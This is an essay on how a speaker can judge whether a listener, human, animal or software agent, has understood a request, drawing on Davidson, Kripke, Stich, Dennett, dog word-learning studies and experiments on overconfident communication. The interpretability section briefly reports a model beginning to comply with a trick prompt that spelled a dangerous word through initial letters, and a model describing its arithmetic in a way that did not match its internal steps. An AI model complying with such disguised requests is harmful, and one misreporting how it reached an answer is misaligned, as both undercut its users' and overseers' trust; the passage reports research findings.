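Davidson held that we can interpret others only if they are like us. *Triangulation* (2021), a philosopher's commentary on his work, quotes at length from the 1992 essay in which he discusses a child learning the word "table". The child makes a sound like "table" near a table, and a teacher rewards it. Davidson finds three patterns of similarity: the child finds tables similar, the teacher finds tables similar, and the teacher finds the child's responses to tables similar.

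An observer who looks only at the child could equally well say that it is responding to the table, to light at its eyes, or to some much earlier cause. Davidson takes the table to be the stimulus because it causes both the child's response and the teacher's. He calls this triangulation, since a line from the child and a line from the teacher meet at the table. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* adds that two people who communicate in this way also respond to each other's responses at roughly the same time.

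The teaching works only if the child and the teacher naturally group things in much the same way. Otherwise the child would generalise from the first few tables to things the teacher found unrelated, and the teacher would never know what to reward. Davidson concludes that nobody could be a speaker without "others enough like oneself".

This gives a speaker different grounds from Mill's for assuming that the listener is like them. People who have talked successfully for years don't have to infer from their own case that they are alike, because their conversations would have failed if they weren't. But this guarantees only the likeness needed to learn and use a shared vocabulary, and two people can have that and still disagree about a signed scan from three years ago.

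In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig separates two uses that Davidson makes of triangulation. One is to argue that only creatures who communicate can have the concept of objective truth. The other, which matters for requests, is to settle which of a thought's many causes the thought is about. Ludwig is sceptical of both. He suspects that what each party finds natural is all that determines the relevant cause, in which case it is hard to see why one person's sense of what stands out shouldn't be enough. If that is right, a speaker who thinks the listener spared the file because of its signature is still relying on what stands out to the speaker.

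Davidson argues in *Externalisms* that responding alike is not enough for thought. All the sunflowers in a field turn together towards the sun, but they aren't following a rule, and adding more sunflowers wouldn't change that. To have the concept of a cow, a creature must be able to mistake something else for a cow and understand that it could be mistaken. Davidson describes an African bird that leads people to beehives, corrects their course when they stray, and shares the honey once they have broken the hive open. He sees no reason to credit the bird with intentions or beliefs, because nothing suggests that it understands that intentions can fail or beliefs can be false. He makes the same point about machines that sort shapes and colours as we do.

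Davidson's standard is stricter than this report's definition of understanding, which a sheepdog could meet without any idea of error. Still, it is useful to check, as he suggests, whether someone changes their mind because the new view fits further observations, and not just because others disagree. An agent that moves a scan to the bin, opens a later letter that refers to the contract, and then puts the scan back gives this kind of evidence.

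Davidson also rejected Alan Turing's proposal that a computer thinks if a questioner can't tell its typed answers from a person's. He argued that the questioner can't observe what in the world causes the answers, and so has nothing on which to triangulate. *Davidson on Turing* grants that grasping some propositions requires causal ties to one's surroundings, but calls the rest of Davidson's argument fallacious. Whoever is right, a file-clearing agent is easier to interpret than Turing's machine because the speaker and the agent both act on the same files. The speaker can replace a signed scan with an unsigned copy and see whether the agent treats it differently.

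### Charity and humanity

Interpreters also need a way to choose between readings that all fit what the other person has said. One is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter should take other people's beliefs to be mostly true by the interpreter's own standards. Neil Wilson proposed a version in 1959 for working out whom or what a name refers to, and Davidson extended it to whole languages. Davidson later called "charity" a misnomer, because he thought interpreters had to see people as sharing a world in order to understand them at all, not out of kindness.

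Richard Grandy, in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), showed that maximising agreement can give the wrong interpretation. Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man at the party who is drinking a martini is out of sight, and he happens to be a philosopher. Everyone would take Paul to mean the man he can see, even though taking him to mean the hidden man would make his remark true. Paul's mistake about the man he can see is easy to explain, whereas we would find it very hard to explain how he could have known about the other.

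Grandy therefore proposed a principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should attribute a pattern of relations among beliefs, desires and the world that is "as similar to our own as possible". He argued that we interpret people partly to predict what they will do, and that the obvious way to predict it is to consider what we would do with their beliefs and desires. An interpreter who does this is simulating the other person. In the case of the drafts with a "B" in the name, an interpreter who maximised agreement would suppose that the new colleague knows they are live, whereas one who followed Grandy would ask how she could have found out, and would expect her to delete them.

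But if we interpret a listener in whatever way makes it most human, our interpretation isn't evidence that it is human-like. Suppose the agent deletes the largest files until it has freed a certain amount of space. Contracts are small, so it keeps them. Grandy's principle would mistakenly favour the interpretation that the agent wants a tidy folder and knows what contracts are worth. The principle helps when we already have reason to think that the listener connects beliefs, desires and actions roughly as we do. We have some reason to think this of a dog, at least about food and walks, but the speaker would first have to find out whether it is true of the agent.

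### "Plus" and "quus"

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) is an argument about what could make it true that someone means one thing rather than another. Scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein held the views in the book, so they often credit them to "Kripke's Wittgenstein". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument and the replies to it.

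Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so you should have answered 5. The suggestion is crazy, but it fits every sum you had done before. Repeating the rule you learned doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule in the same way. A mental image or a special feeling of meaning addition doesn't help either. Your dispositions don't settle what you meant, because you have none for numbers too large to take in, and people are sometimes disposed to make mistakes.

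The same problem arises with requests. An agent might have cleared fifty folders exactly as the speaker would have. This is consistent with the agent taking "old" to mean "no longer needed". But if none of those folders contained a scan from before 2020, it is equally consistent with the agent taking "old" to mean "no longer needed, or scanned before 2020".

Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about a person settles what they mean, and asks instead when people may say that someone means something. Smith may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if Jones's answers agree often enough with those Smith is inclined to give. Jones can make mistakes if Smith can still see him as following the right procedure. Someone who answers 28 to 19 + 19 has probably forgotten to carry the one, while someone who answers 5 to 68 + 57 is doing something other than adding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of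 Philosophy quotes a version in which Jones has to agree with the community, especially on simple sums. It illustrates why the practice is useful with a customer buying five apples, who wants the grocer to keep counting as the customer does.

For requests, it is safer to compare the listener's response with the community's than with one person's. If Smith thinks that anything over two years old is rubbish, comparison with Smith alone would count in favour of an agent that deletes old contracts.

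On this view, the speaker can attribute understanding to a listener whose answers agree with their own, without showing that the listener is like them inside. That makes it the easiest version of the similarity account to extend to non-human listeners. Jones's body and ancestry don't matter, so a parrot or a program could in principle qualify. Kripke considered whether a machine could supply the missing fact about meaning. He replied that real machines break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended. An observer who says that a calculator "adds" is therefore relying partly on what its builders intended. The view also allows for mistakes, but Smith should count bizarre ones more heavily than ordinary slips. An agent makes a bizarre mistake if, for example, it spares forty-nine contracts and then deletes the fiftieth because the file name contains an emoji.

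Paul Boghossian and others object that the sceptical solution undermines itself. They argue that it depends on a norm for when to say that Jones means addition, and therefore on facts about whether people comply with that norm, but the sceptic has denied that there are any such facts. Davidson asks why Jones ought to go on as others do. They can punish him for being different, but that would only teach him that they dislike it. Davidson also repeats Warren Goldfarb's question of how we can tell whether two speakers' answers are relevantly alike if we can't tell whether one speaker's answers go on in the same way.

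Goldfarb's question is the important one for a speaker deciding whether to trust an agent. Two listeners who both keep the contract agree if the relevant response is keeping it, but not if the relevant response is keeping whatever the firm might need in a dispute. Smith has to choose which response to compare before counting any agreement, and will naturally choose the one that seems obvious to Smith.

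### Stich on belief as resemblance

Stephen Stich argued in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) that similarity is part of what we claim when we ascribe a belief. If Smith says that Jones believes the contract is in force, Smith means roughly that Jones is in a state similar to the one that would lead Smith to say sincerely, "The contract is in force." The states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in what they refer to. Which of these matters most depends on why Smith is talking about Jones.

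Stich's best-known example is Mrs T, an elderly woman who had known since her youth that an assassin killed President McKinley. As her memory failed, she went on saying "McKinley was assassinated", but could no longer say what an assassination was, or whether McKinley was dead. Most people hesitate to say that she still believed it. She lost the belief gradually, as the beliefs surrounding it faded until too little resemblance to our own remained.

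Stich expected the same thing to happen with animals. We naturally say that a dog believes there is meat in its bowl, even though the dog doesn't know that meat comes from animals or that butchers sell it. If someone asks whether the dog really has a belief about *meat*, there is no good answer. If people's beliefs differ enough from ours, our language might have no sentence that expresses what they think. Stich concluded that ascribing beliefs by comparison with ourselves is a poor way to describe animals and such people, not that their minds are empty. He thought a science of the mind should find another way.

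His account describes what an ascriber is committed to, but gives no reason to think that a given listener is similar. But it lets the standard of similarity vary with the purpose, which suits the way people talk about software. A speaker who only wants to know what will happen to the file can say that the agent "knows" the contract is in force if the agent has a state that will make it spare the contract. The same words would mislead someone about to ask the agent for legal advice.

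A listener might therefore understand a request even when people can't ascribe beliefs to it, since understanding depends on what the listener can sort correctly. But correct sorting still depends partly on beliefs. A listener who has never heard of a dispute over a delivery has no reason to keep the only photographs of the damage, so a listener with few related beliefs will eventually sort something wrongly.

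### One's own reading as a sample of one

Stephen Hoch, in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (1987), and Robyn Dawes, in *Statistical Criteria for Establishing a Truly False Consensus Effect* (1989), pointed out that some projection is statistically sound, although psychologists had long treated it as a bias. A person's own response is evidence about how people respond, so ignoring it wastes information.

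Let *p* be the share of people who would read "old" as "no longer needed". A speaker who knows nothing about *p* might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, in which case its expected value is 1/2. The speaker then reads the request and takes it that way. If the speaker is a random draw from the population, the chance of this was *p*, so by Bayes's rule each value of *p* now gets a weight proportional to *p*. For the weights to add up to one, the new density has to be 2*p*, and the new expected share is:

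∫₀¹ *p* × 2*p* d*p* = 2/3

One case is weak evidence, but by this calculation it should raise the estimate of someone who knew nothing from 50% to about 67%. This answers the objection that one case proves nothing.

A stranger's reading of the request would have moved the estimate as far as one's own. If *k* people out of *n* have taken the request in a certain way, the same reasoning gives (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the expected share of people who take it that way. A speaker who knows that 40 out of 100 people share their reading of "old" should expect a share of about 40.2%. If the speaker's own reading wasn't among the hundred, adding it raises the figure to 40.8%.

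A share of 2/3 is also modest for someone who wants a listener to understand a request across varied cases. If a request has five separate points, and the listener has an independent 2/3 chance of taking each as the speaker does, the chance that the listener will take all five that way is about 13%.

The defence also works less well for the person who wrote the request than for a bystander who reads it and wonders how others will take it. Someone who writes "Clear the old files out" already knows what it is supposed to mean, so their reading isn't a random draw from the readings of people who see the words for the first time.

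The most important condition is that the speaker and the listener are draws from the same population. Suppose the speaker thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the agent belongs with people in how it reads such requests, and would otherwise leave the estimate at 1/2. The chance that it shares the speaker's reading is then:

0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/2 ≈ 0.53

The speaker's own reading has added about three percentage points. It can't raise the 0.2, because the speaker was equally likely to read the request that way whether or not the agent belongs with people.

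Observing a listener of the same kind is far more informative. Suppose the speaker has seen one other agent of this kind interpret "old" as the speaker does. Even if agents form a population of their own, that single observation raises the expected share who share the speaker's reading from 1/2 to 2/3. The agreement also makes a common population slightly more likely, raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.25. Together, these give an expected share of about 0.69, compared with 0.67 from the other agent's reading alone.

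So a speaker who wants to project onto a non-human listener has to get the 0.2 from a source other than projection. The value might be close to 1 for a new colleague from the same trade. The human writing in a language model's training is a reason to set the value higher for it than for most machines. But the relevant population can change with the response being predicted. A model might resemble people in how it interprets the word "old" but differ from them in how much it hesitates before deleting the only copy of something.

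## Judging without using oneself as the model

A speaker needs evidence about agents to estimate how closely an agent resembles people. Someone who has that evidence might judge better by using it directly and leaving their own reaction out.

### General knowledge about minds

On the theory-based account, people predict and explain behaviour using stored information about how minds work. *Second Thoughts on Simulation* allows that some of this information may be wrong. Most of the information is tacit, so people use it without being able to state it, much as they use the grammar of their language. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, point out that cognitive scientists explain many other abilities in the same way, such as recognising objects and solving mathematical problems.

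Stich and Nichols also cite an experiment with children that is hard to explain by simulation. A child and another person looked into a container and agreed that it held only one kind of sweet, chocolate nuts. The experimenter then moved one sweet into an opaque bag while either the child or the other person couldn't see, and told that person about the move. Four-year-olds who missed the move inferred that the bag held a chocolate nut. But when the other person missed it, most four-year-olds said that this person didn't know what was in the bag. If they had simulated the other person, they would have made the same inference and answered correctly. Stich and Nichols think the children were applying a rule that people know what they have seen, and hadn't yet learned that people can also know things by inference. Six-year-olds generally answered correctly. This is good evidence about four-year-olds,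 though adults may use both simulation and rules.

A theory is useful to a speaker with an unfamiliar listener because the speaker can change one part of it and keep the rest. They might keep the principle that a listener acts on what it has read, but drop the one that a listener hesitates before doing something drastic. Not every version of the account makes this easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) contrasts Jerry Fodor's view with Alison Gopnik's. Fodor thought that the theory is held in a specialised mental module that a person's wider knowledge doesn't affect. Gopnik thinks that children build and revise their theories as scientists do, and typically add the idea of a false belief at around four. If Fodor was right, reading about language models wouldn't change a speaker's quick judgements about the agent, though the speaker could still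 correct them by deliberate reasoning.

The main objection is that people developed their theories by dealing with other people. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, admit that similarity probably plays a part even in theory-based predictions. Suppose Nichols wants to predict who Stich would think was president if Bill Clinton died. The answer depends on whether Stich believes that Al Gore is vice president, which the two have never discussed. Nichols would assume that Stich believes what he does. They know of hardly any other serious proposal for how a theory could fill such gaps. A speaker who fills gaps this way will assume that the agent also knows the drafts with a "B" in the name are live.

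A defender can reply that a theory about people may still be justified for other listeners if tests on those listeners support it. Because the theory's principles are separate, the speaker can test them one at a time, for instance by asking the agent to report what is in a scan. A speaker who treats the agent as an office worker without running such tests is engaging in anthropomorphic projection, even if they never imagine being the agent.

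### What people fail to predict about themselves

Stich and Nichols's best-known argument against simulation concerns quirks in decision-making that people don't know about. An engineer can test a model aeroplane without knowing why it behaves as it does. Likewise, if people predicted each other by running their own decision-making, their predictions would reflect any quirk in it, even one they didn't know about. If they used a theory instead, a quirk missing from the theory would lead to mistakes.

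Stich and Nichols gave three examples of such mistakes. Shoppers who compared identical garments strongly preferred those on the right. People who had bought a $1 lottery ticket wanted an average of $1.96 to sell it back if the seller had handed it to them, but $8.67 if they had chosen it themselves. People who came to believe they were good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones went on believing it after learning that the evidence of their skill was phony. When Stich described the lottery experiment to large undergraduate classes and asked what they would do, almost nobody predicted the result.

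Some of these effects are not reliable enough to support the argument. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (2006), Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues found that the preference for the right appeared in only one spatial arrangement, and that people could predict it when they had enough detail to imagine the situation properly. In *Choice or No Choice* (1995), another group including Kuehberger failed to reproduce the difference in ticket prices in four experiments. Nichols, Stich and colleagues replied in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* that the difference did appear in their study, and that people who had all the details still failed to predict it.

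Loewenstein and Adler's experiment with mugs is harder to dismiss. They let people examine a mug, then asked them to imagine owning it and name the lowest price they would sell it for. Shortly afterwards they gave the same people a similar mug and offered to buy it back. People asked for more than they had predicted.

Heal replies that such cases fall outside her account, which covers only thoughts linked by reasons. Owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so we shouldn't expect someone simulating an owner to foresee the higher price. Stich and Nichols object that Heal's idea of a reason can be stretched to fit the results. They compare the mug with a story by Kahneman and Tversky about two travellers who reach the airport half an hour late. Mr Crane's flight left on time, while Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked who would be more upset, 96% of people said Mr Tees.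 People predict his reaction easily even though he has no obvious reason to be more upset, since both men missed their flights and neither could have helped it.

Stich and Nichols suggest that Heal should drop the appeal to reasons and say only that some mental processes respond to real beliefs and desires but not to imagined ones. Researchers would have to find out which processes do. They concede that this version could explain any systematic error once it had been observed, but so could the theory-based account, by supposing that people's theory is wrong at that point. They also accept Heal's point that a simulation can go wrong because of what the person simulating believes. For example, someone who is furious because they think a colleague has erased their files may reach a different decision in a simulation than they would when calm. In *Rethinking Co-cognition*, they agree that their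 original test isn't a useful way to decide between the accounts.

So the argument from ignorance doesn't settle how people judge others, but it gives speakers a reason to distrust what they imagine. Someone who confidently imagines asking before deleting a contract may be wrong about what they would do themselves, regardless of what the agent would do.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed that we can predict many things, including people, animals and chess computers, by treating them as rational agents. We work out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett called this the intentional stance. A speaker who takes this stance towards the software agent might reason that it has read the contract, so it ought to believe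 that the contract is in force. The speaker might then predict that it will keep the file, because its purpose is to help its users and they would suffer if the contract disappeared.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are about as real as centres of gravity, which engineers use in calculations without expecting to find them inside an object. Grzankowski and colleagues note that, for Dennett, attributing mental states is justified if it has predictive power. A speaker could therefore be justified in saying that an animal or a machine understood a request without claiming that anything inside it resembles a human mind.

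In both simulation and the stance, the speaker assigns beliefs and goals to the listener and works out what to do given them. A speaker using the stance may well do this by imagining being in the listener's place. But simulation predicts what the speaker would decide there, while the stance predicts what it would be rational to decide. A perfect simulation of an owner in the mug experiment would include the reluctance to sell. The stance would not predict that reluctance unless owning the mug gave the person a reason for it. The stance also needs only a good record of predictions, so the speaker's and listener's minds don't have to be alike.

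The stance's correct predictions, however, support an attribution of understanding only if simpler descriptions of the agent would miss them. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett considers someone who says that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we could predict that anyway. Similarly, if an agent deletes everything that nobody has opened for two years, the two-year rule predicts its behaviour at least as well as any story about its grasp of contracts.

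A common objection is that "rational" may just mean "rational by the interpreter's standards". A speaker might think it obviously sensible to keep a signed contract but not a three-year-old photograph, and will expect the agent to agree. Dennett can reply that bad standards produce bad predictions, so the interpreter will have to change those standards or give up the stance. This is a fair reply when the agent handles many folders, but for the first folder the speaker has only their own standards. Dennett also accepts, as Quine did for translation, that more than one interpretation can fit the same behaviour.

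### Going by the listener's record

A speaker can also judge by how this listener, or others of its kind, responded to earlier requests. This resembles Pickering and Garrod's prediction by association. If an agent has handled all 20 folders so far correctly, the formula used earlier for shared readings gives a 21/22 chance, or about 95%, that it will handle the next one correctly. This estimate holds only if the next folder is like the previous 20.

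Experiments with dogs show how researchers can record an animal's responses to requests without assuming that it has a human-like mind. In *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog* (2004), Kaminski, Call and Fischer tested Rico, a border collie whose owners reported that he knew the names of about 200 objects, mostly toys. They divided the objects into 20 sets of ten. For each set, an experimenter laid out the objects in a separate room, and the owner asked Rico to fetch two, one after the other. Rico brought the right object 37 times out of 40. Chance would have produced about four correct choices. He couldn't see anyone while he was choosing, so he couldn't have relied on unintended visual cues like those that guided Clever Hans, a horse once thought to do arithmetic.

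The researchers then put an unfamiliar toy among seven familiar ones, and the owner asked for it by a name Rico had never heard. He fetched it in seven sessions out of ten, apparently by ruling out the toys whose names he knew. Four weeks later, he picked the same toy from four familiar and four completely new ones in three sessions out of six. The researchers compared this with how young children learn a word from a single encounter.

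In his commentary *Can a Dog Learn a Word?* (2004), the psychologist Paul Bloom questioned whether Rico understood names at all. A child who knows the word "sock" can use it to ask for a sock or to notice that one is missing. For Rico, "sock" might have meant only "fetch the sock".

Pilley and Reid addressed this in *Border Collie Comprehends Object Names as Verbal Referents* (2011). Over three years they taught another border collie, Chaser, the names of 1,022 objects. They tested her on sets of 20, and she got at least 18 right in each set. They then randomly combined three names with three commands, which were to take the object, touch it with her nose or put a paw on it. Chaser did what each combination required, which she couldn't have done if each name had meant "fetch". She also learned "toy" as a word for the things she was allowed to play with, although other household objects looked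 much like them. "Toy" therefore resembles "old" in the folder request more than the name of a single object does.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that Rico had learned a word from one encounter. In *Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier* (2012), Griebel and Oller repeated Rico's tests with Bailey, a terrier who knew 117 toys by name. She passed them all, including the later memory test. But when they offered her a choice between two of the recently named toys, she repeatedly failed to pick the right one. She had been ruling out other toys without learning which name went with which new toy. Nobody had given Rico this test, so he may have been doing the same.

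Both collies understood a range of requests to fetch things, by the definition of understanding used here, because they could tell which object would satisfy each request. This is true even if Bloom is right that a dog's words don't refer to things as a child's do. But it doesn't show that the collies would understand a request about something other than objects and what to do with them.

Past responses don't determine future ones, which is the standard objection to relying on a record. Kripke's sceptic could always find another rule that fits them all. Griebel and Oller's test suggests a practical answer. Learning a name and ruling out the alternatives had led to the same choices, so they set up a case in which the two would lead to different ones. Similarly, a speaker can test the agent with a contract that nobody has opened for two years. Such tests can't eliminate every possible rule,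 but they can eliminate the ones most likely to lose the firm a contract.

Records of failure should be interpreted with the caution that Grzankowski and colleagues urge. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily answer "two", even though they know that it was Noah. Early or smaller language models often made the same mistake.

### Looking inside the system

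Researchers can also study what happens inside a language model between the request and the response, which is called interpretability research. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced some of the steps by which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". They found internal activity corresponding to Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity corresponding to California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had reached its answer by way of the state, rather than simply having memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin".

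In a similar experiment with the folder, researchers might look for internal activity that tracks whether a document is still in force, change that activity, and see whether the agent now deletes the contract. If it does, that would be evidence that the agent had kept the contract because it was in force, not because of its file size or the date someone last opened it. Such direct evidence is hard to get from behaviour alone.

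Evidence from inside a model can also count against understanding. Lindsey and colleagues studied a trick request that spelled a dangerous word with the first letters of other words. The model began to comply. They found that it had extracted the letters separately, with no sign that it had put the word together internally before writing it. Someone who saw only the reply might have concluded that the model had understood the request from the start.

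A model's explanation of its own reasoning can be wrong, so finding out how it reached an answer requires examining its internal steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. An agent's explanation of why it spared the contract could likewise be a typical human explanation that doesn't describe what the agent did.

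These methods have serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues reported that theirs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the model they studied is several generations behind the leading models of 2026. Researchers also decide what internal activity represents partly from which texts trigger it, so they describe it in human categories. Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that internal and behavioural evidence bear jointly on whether a system is intelligent. That seems the right approach to understanding too, since an internal state that tracks contracts is of little use to the speaker unless it affects what happens to the contracts.

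### Who decides which responses are correct?

None of these methods requires the speaker to use their own mind as a model of the listener's. But someone still has to decide which responses count as correct. Rico's response counted as correct if he brought the item his owner meant by the word. Kripke's condition that Jones's answers agree with Smith's likewise makes Smith's answers the standard for Jones's.

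What the speaker wants sets the standard for understanding a request, so this much agreement isn't an extra assumption about the listener. The listener can meet that standard in its own way, by smell or by ruling out alternatives, as long as it keeps doing so when the cases change.

What should count as correct is less clear when nobody has asked for anything. Gilestro describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugary reward. On their turn, the observers used the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen the demonstrator move. Gilestro counts this as a success because the bees had generalised, but a researcher who thought the task was to copy the demonstrator would have counted it as a mistake.

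People also choose tests that reflect their own abilities. Gilestro suggests that we recognise intelligence in octopuses partly because they open jars and find their way through mazes, as people do. Fish do badly on such tests, though they may have a good memory for three-dimensional space, which the tests don't measure.

Gilestro proposes that anyone who doubts a system's intelligence should name a test that someone could run, accept the same result as evidence in a human or an animal, and fix the test before seeing the outcome. A speaker can follow this advice by writing down, before the agent starts, which files it must keep. This prevents the speaker from adjusting the standard afterwards to suit what the agent did. But the list will include only the kinds of file the speaker thought of, probably by imagining doing the job.

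## How well the two methods work between people

Simulation and the similarity assumption both start from the speaker's own mind, so they should work best when the listener is another person. If a speaker misjudges colleagues a third of the time, misjudging a software agent just as often wouldn't show that the agent is too unlike a person for the method to work. Researchers have measured this human baseline less than one might expect. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) complain in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* that research on judging other minds has concentrated on what abilities people have and neglected how well they perform.

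### Speakers who think the listener has understood

For a 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to pick one of 25 well-known songs and tap its rhythm for a listener, who tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but listeners named only three of 120 songs. Listeners heard only the taps, without the tune that the tappers heard in their heads.

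The psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly reported a comparable test with speech in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). In 40 pairs, one person read out ambiguous sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", trying to convey either that Angela had the gun or that the man did. Although the speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous, they thought the listener had understood 72% of the time, compared with an actual rate of 61%, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper.

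The University of Chicago's news office gives more detail in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*. When listeners had understood, speakers wrongly thought they hadn't in 12% of cases. The news office also says that when speakers thought they had succeeded, they had failed in 46% of cases, but this doesn't fit the other figures. They add up if 46% is how often speakers thought they had succeeded when the listener had misunderstood:

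0.61 × 0.88 + 0.39 × 0.46 ≈ 0.72

On that reading, about a quarter of the sentences that speakers thought had succeeded had failed. This is less than "nearly half", but speakers would still want to know about it when a misunderstanding could cause a serious loss, such as the destruction of the only copy of a contract.

Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, tested listeners who didn't know the speaker's language. They first had 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers sit back to back. The speaker said an ambiguous phrase, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four meanings by voice alone, such as suspicion that the other person was unfaithful or anger that they were half an hour late. After each phrase, the speaker guessed whether the partner had picked the right meaning, and whether someone who knew no Chinese would pick it from a recording.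 The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans, who had English translations of the phrases and possible meanings.

Random guessing would have given 25% correct answers. The Chinese listeners got 44% right, but the speakers estimated 70% and the listeners themselves estimated 85%. The Americans got 35% right, but the speakers estimated 50% and the Americans themselves estimated 65%. The speakers allowed too much for the language barrier, since their estimate was 20 percentage points lower for the Americans, while actual success was only nine points lower. They still overestimated the Americans' success because their estimate for the Chinese listeners was so high.

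These percentages don't show how often people misunderstand each other in ordinary life. The researchers chose ambiguous phrases and assigned the meanings at random, so listeners couldn't use the context as they would with a call for a "pump" at a fire. On the other hand, Lau and colleagues point out that everyone in their experiment knew the phrases were ambiguous, a warning people rarely get in conversation. The more general problem is that speakers could hardly tell their successes from their failures. The correlation between a speaker's confidence and the Chinese listener's accuracy averaged only 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

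### Likeness and overconfidence

The psychologist Daniel Ames proposed that people project onto those they see as similar to themselves and judge others by group stereotypes. In three studies published in 2004, he varied how similar the other person seemed, and the results supported his proposal. Ishii and Takezawa, in *Strategies for the inference of mental states*, also describe projection and stereotyping as strategies that people use selectively.

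A stereotype is a crude theory about a kind of person, so Ames's result suggests that people switch between the methods that the similarity and theory-based accounts describe, depending on who the listener is. This is sensible if they judge similarity well. But a manager might project their own knowledge onto a new colleague because both went to the same university, which doesn't affect whether the colleague knows that drafts marked "B" are live.

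Feeling close to someone can also make communication worse. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Carter, Epley and colleagues had people follow directions from a friend or a stranger. Those directed by a friend more often looked at or reached for an object that the friend couldn't see and so couldn't have meant. In two further experiments, speakers using ambiguous phrases overestimated their success more with friends or spouses than with strangers. Carter and colleagues think people keep track of a stranger's perspective because they know they have to, but make less effort to do so with a friend.

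*Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) reports that Italians overestimated their understanding of a Spanish speaker more than their understanding of someone speaking Northern Jiangsu Chinese, while native Mandarin speakers did the reverse. Both groups were more confident with the language closer to their own, which helped to explain why they overestimated their understanding of it more.

Speakers are more likely to be understood by listeners who are really like them, but feeling alike can raise speakers' confidence more than real likeness raises their chances of being understood. In Lau and colleagues' experiment, speakers overestimated their success by 26 points when the listener shared their language and by 15 when the listener didn't.

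### Imagining another view or asking for it

According to simulation theorists, people start by projecting and then adjust for the differences they notice. If so, people might judge better when told to imagine the other person's point of view. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports a survey of 336 people, about 68% of whom predicted that this instruction would improve accuracy.

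Eyal and colleagues tested the prediction in 25 experiments. Some participants received the instruction and others did the task without it. The tasks included reading emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones, detecting lies, and predicting which activities a spouse would prefer. The instruction made people less egocentric and occasionally more confident, but it didn't consistently make them more accurate and, if anything, made them slightly less accurate.

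Eyal and colleagues explain that relying less on your own view helps only if you replace it with something better. They cite Stephen Hoch's 1987 finding that married couples would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had relied entirely on their own. Husbands and wives tended to have similar preferences, so whatever else they used was a worse guide. This is a real example of what the statistical defence of projection describes. Many earlier studies made perspective taking look more useful than it is because the researchers chose situations where they knew people's views differed, such as between buyers and sellers.

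In a final experiment, participants who learned the other person's views through conversation became more accurate, while those who only imagined those views did not. The review *Through a looking glass, darkly* likewise concludes that asking is the most widely effective way to improve accuracy.

A simulation theorist can object that the people who received no instruction may have been simulating anyway. The experiments would then show that trying harder to simulate doesn't help, not that simulation is useless. The objection is fair, and most of the tasks were also quite unlike judging whether someone has understood a request. But Eyal and colleagues' explanation applies to requests too. A speaker can imagine the new colleague's first week in great detail and still not know whether anyone has told her about the "B" drafts, but could find out by asking her.

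### Speakers who know what the listener lacks

Speakers might do better if they were told what the listener may not know. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, tested this with an online game in which people wrote requests for help on behalf of a robot. Other people then tried to carry out the requests, for instance by driving the robot to a hidden goal or connecting two of its parts. Whatever their actual experience of robots, listeners were labelled "experts" if they saw useful information such as the names of the parts, and "novices" if they did the same task without it. Speakers knew what information a listener might lack, and listeners couldn't ask them questions.

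For the 321 requests with results from both kinds of listener, experts succeeded with 76.9% and novices with 60.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because many of the results came from the same people. The gap remained statistically significant in several analyses that allowed for this, but not in one that compared each listener's overall success rate (p = 0.076).

The clearest failures came from the task of connecting robot parts. The parts had invented names, such as "Vornak", that novices couldn't see. When requests used only the names, experts succeeded 88.9% of the time and novices 7.3%. When requests described how the parts looked without naming them, experts succeeded 85.7% of the time and novices 68.8%. The speakers who used only names had been warned that the listener might not see the names. Some may have forgotten the warning once they started writing, which would be a failure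 of quarantine, the step in simulation that keeps out what the listener doesn't know. Others may have taken the chance that an expert would read the request, since speakers in this task didn't know which kind of listener they would get.

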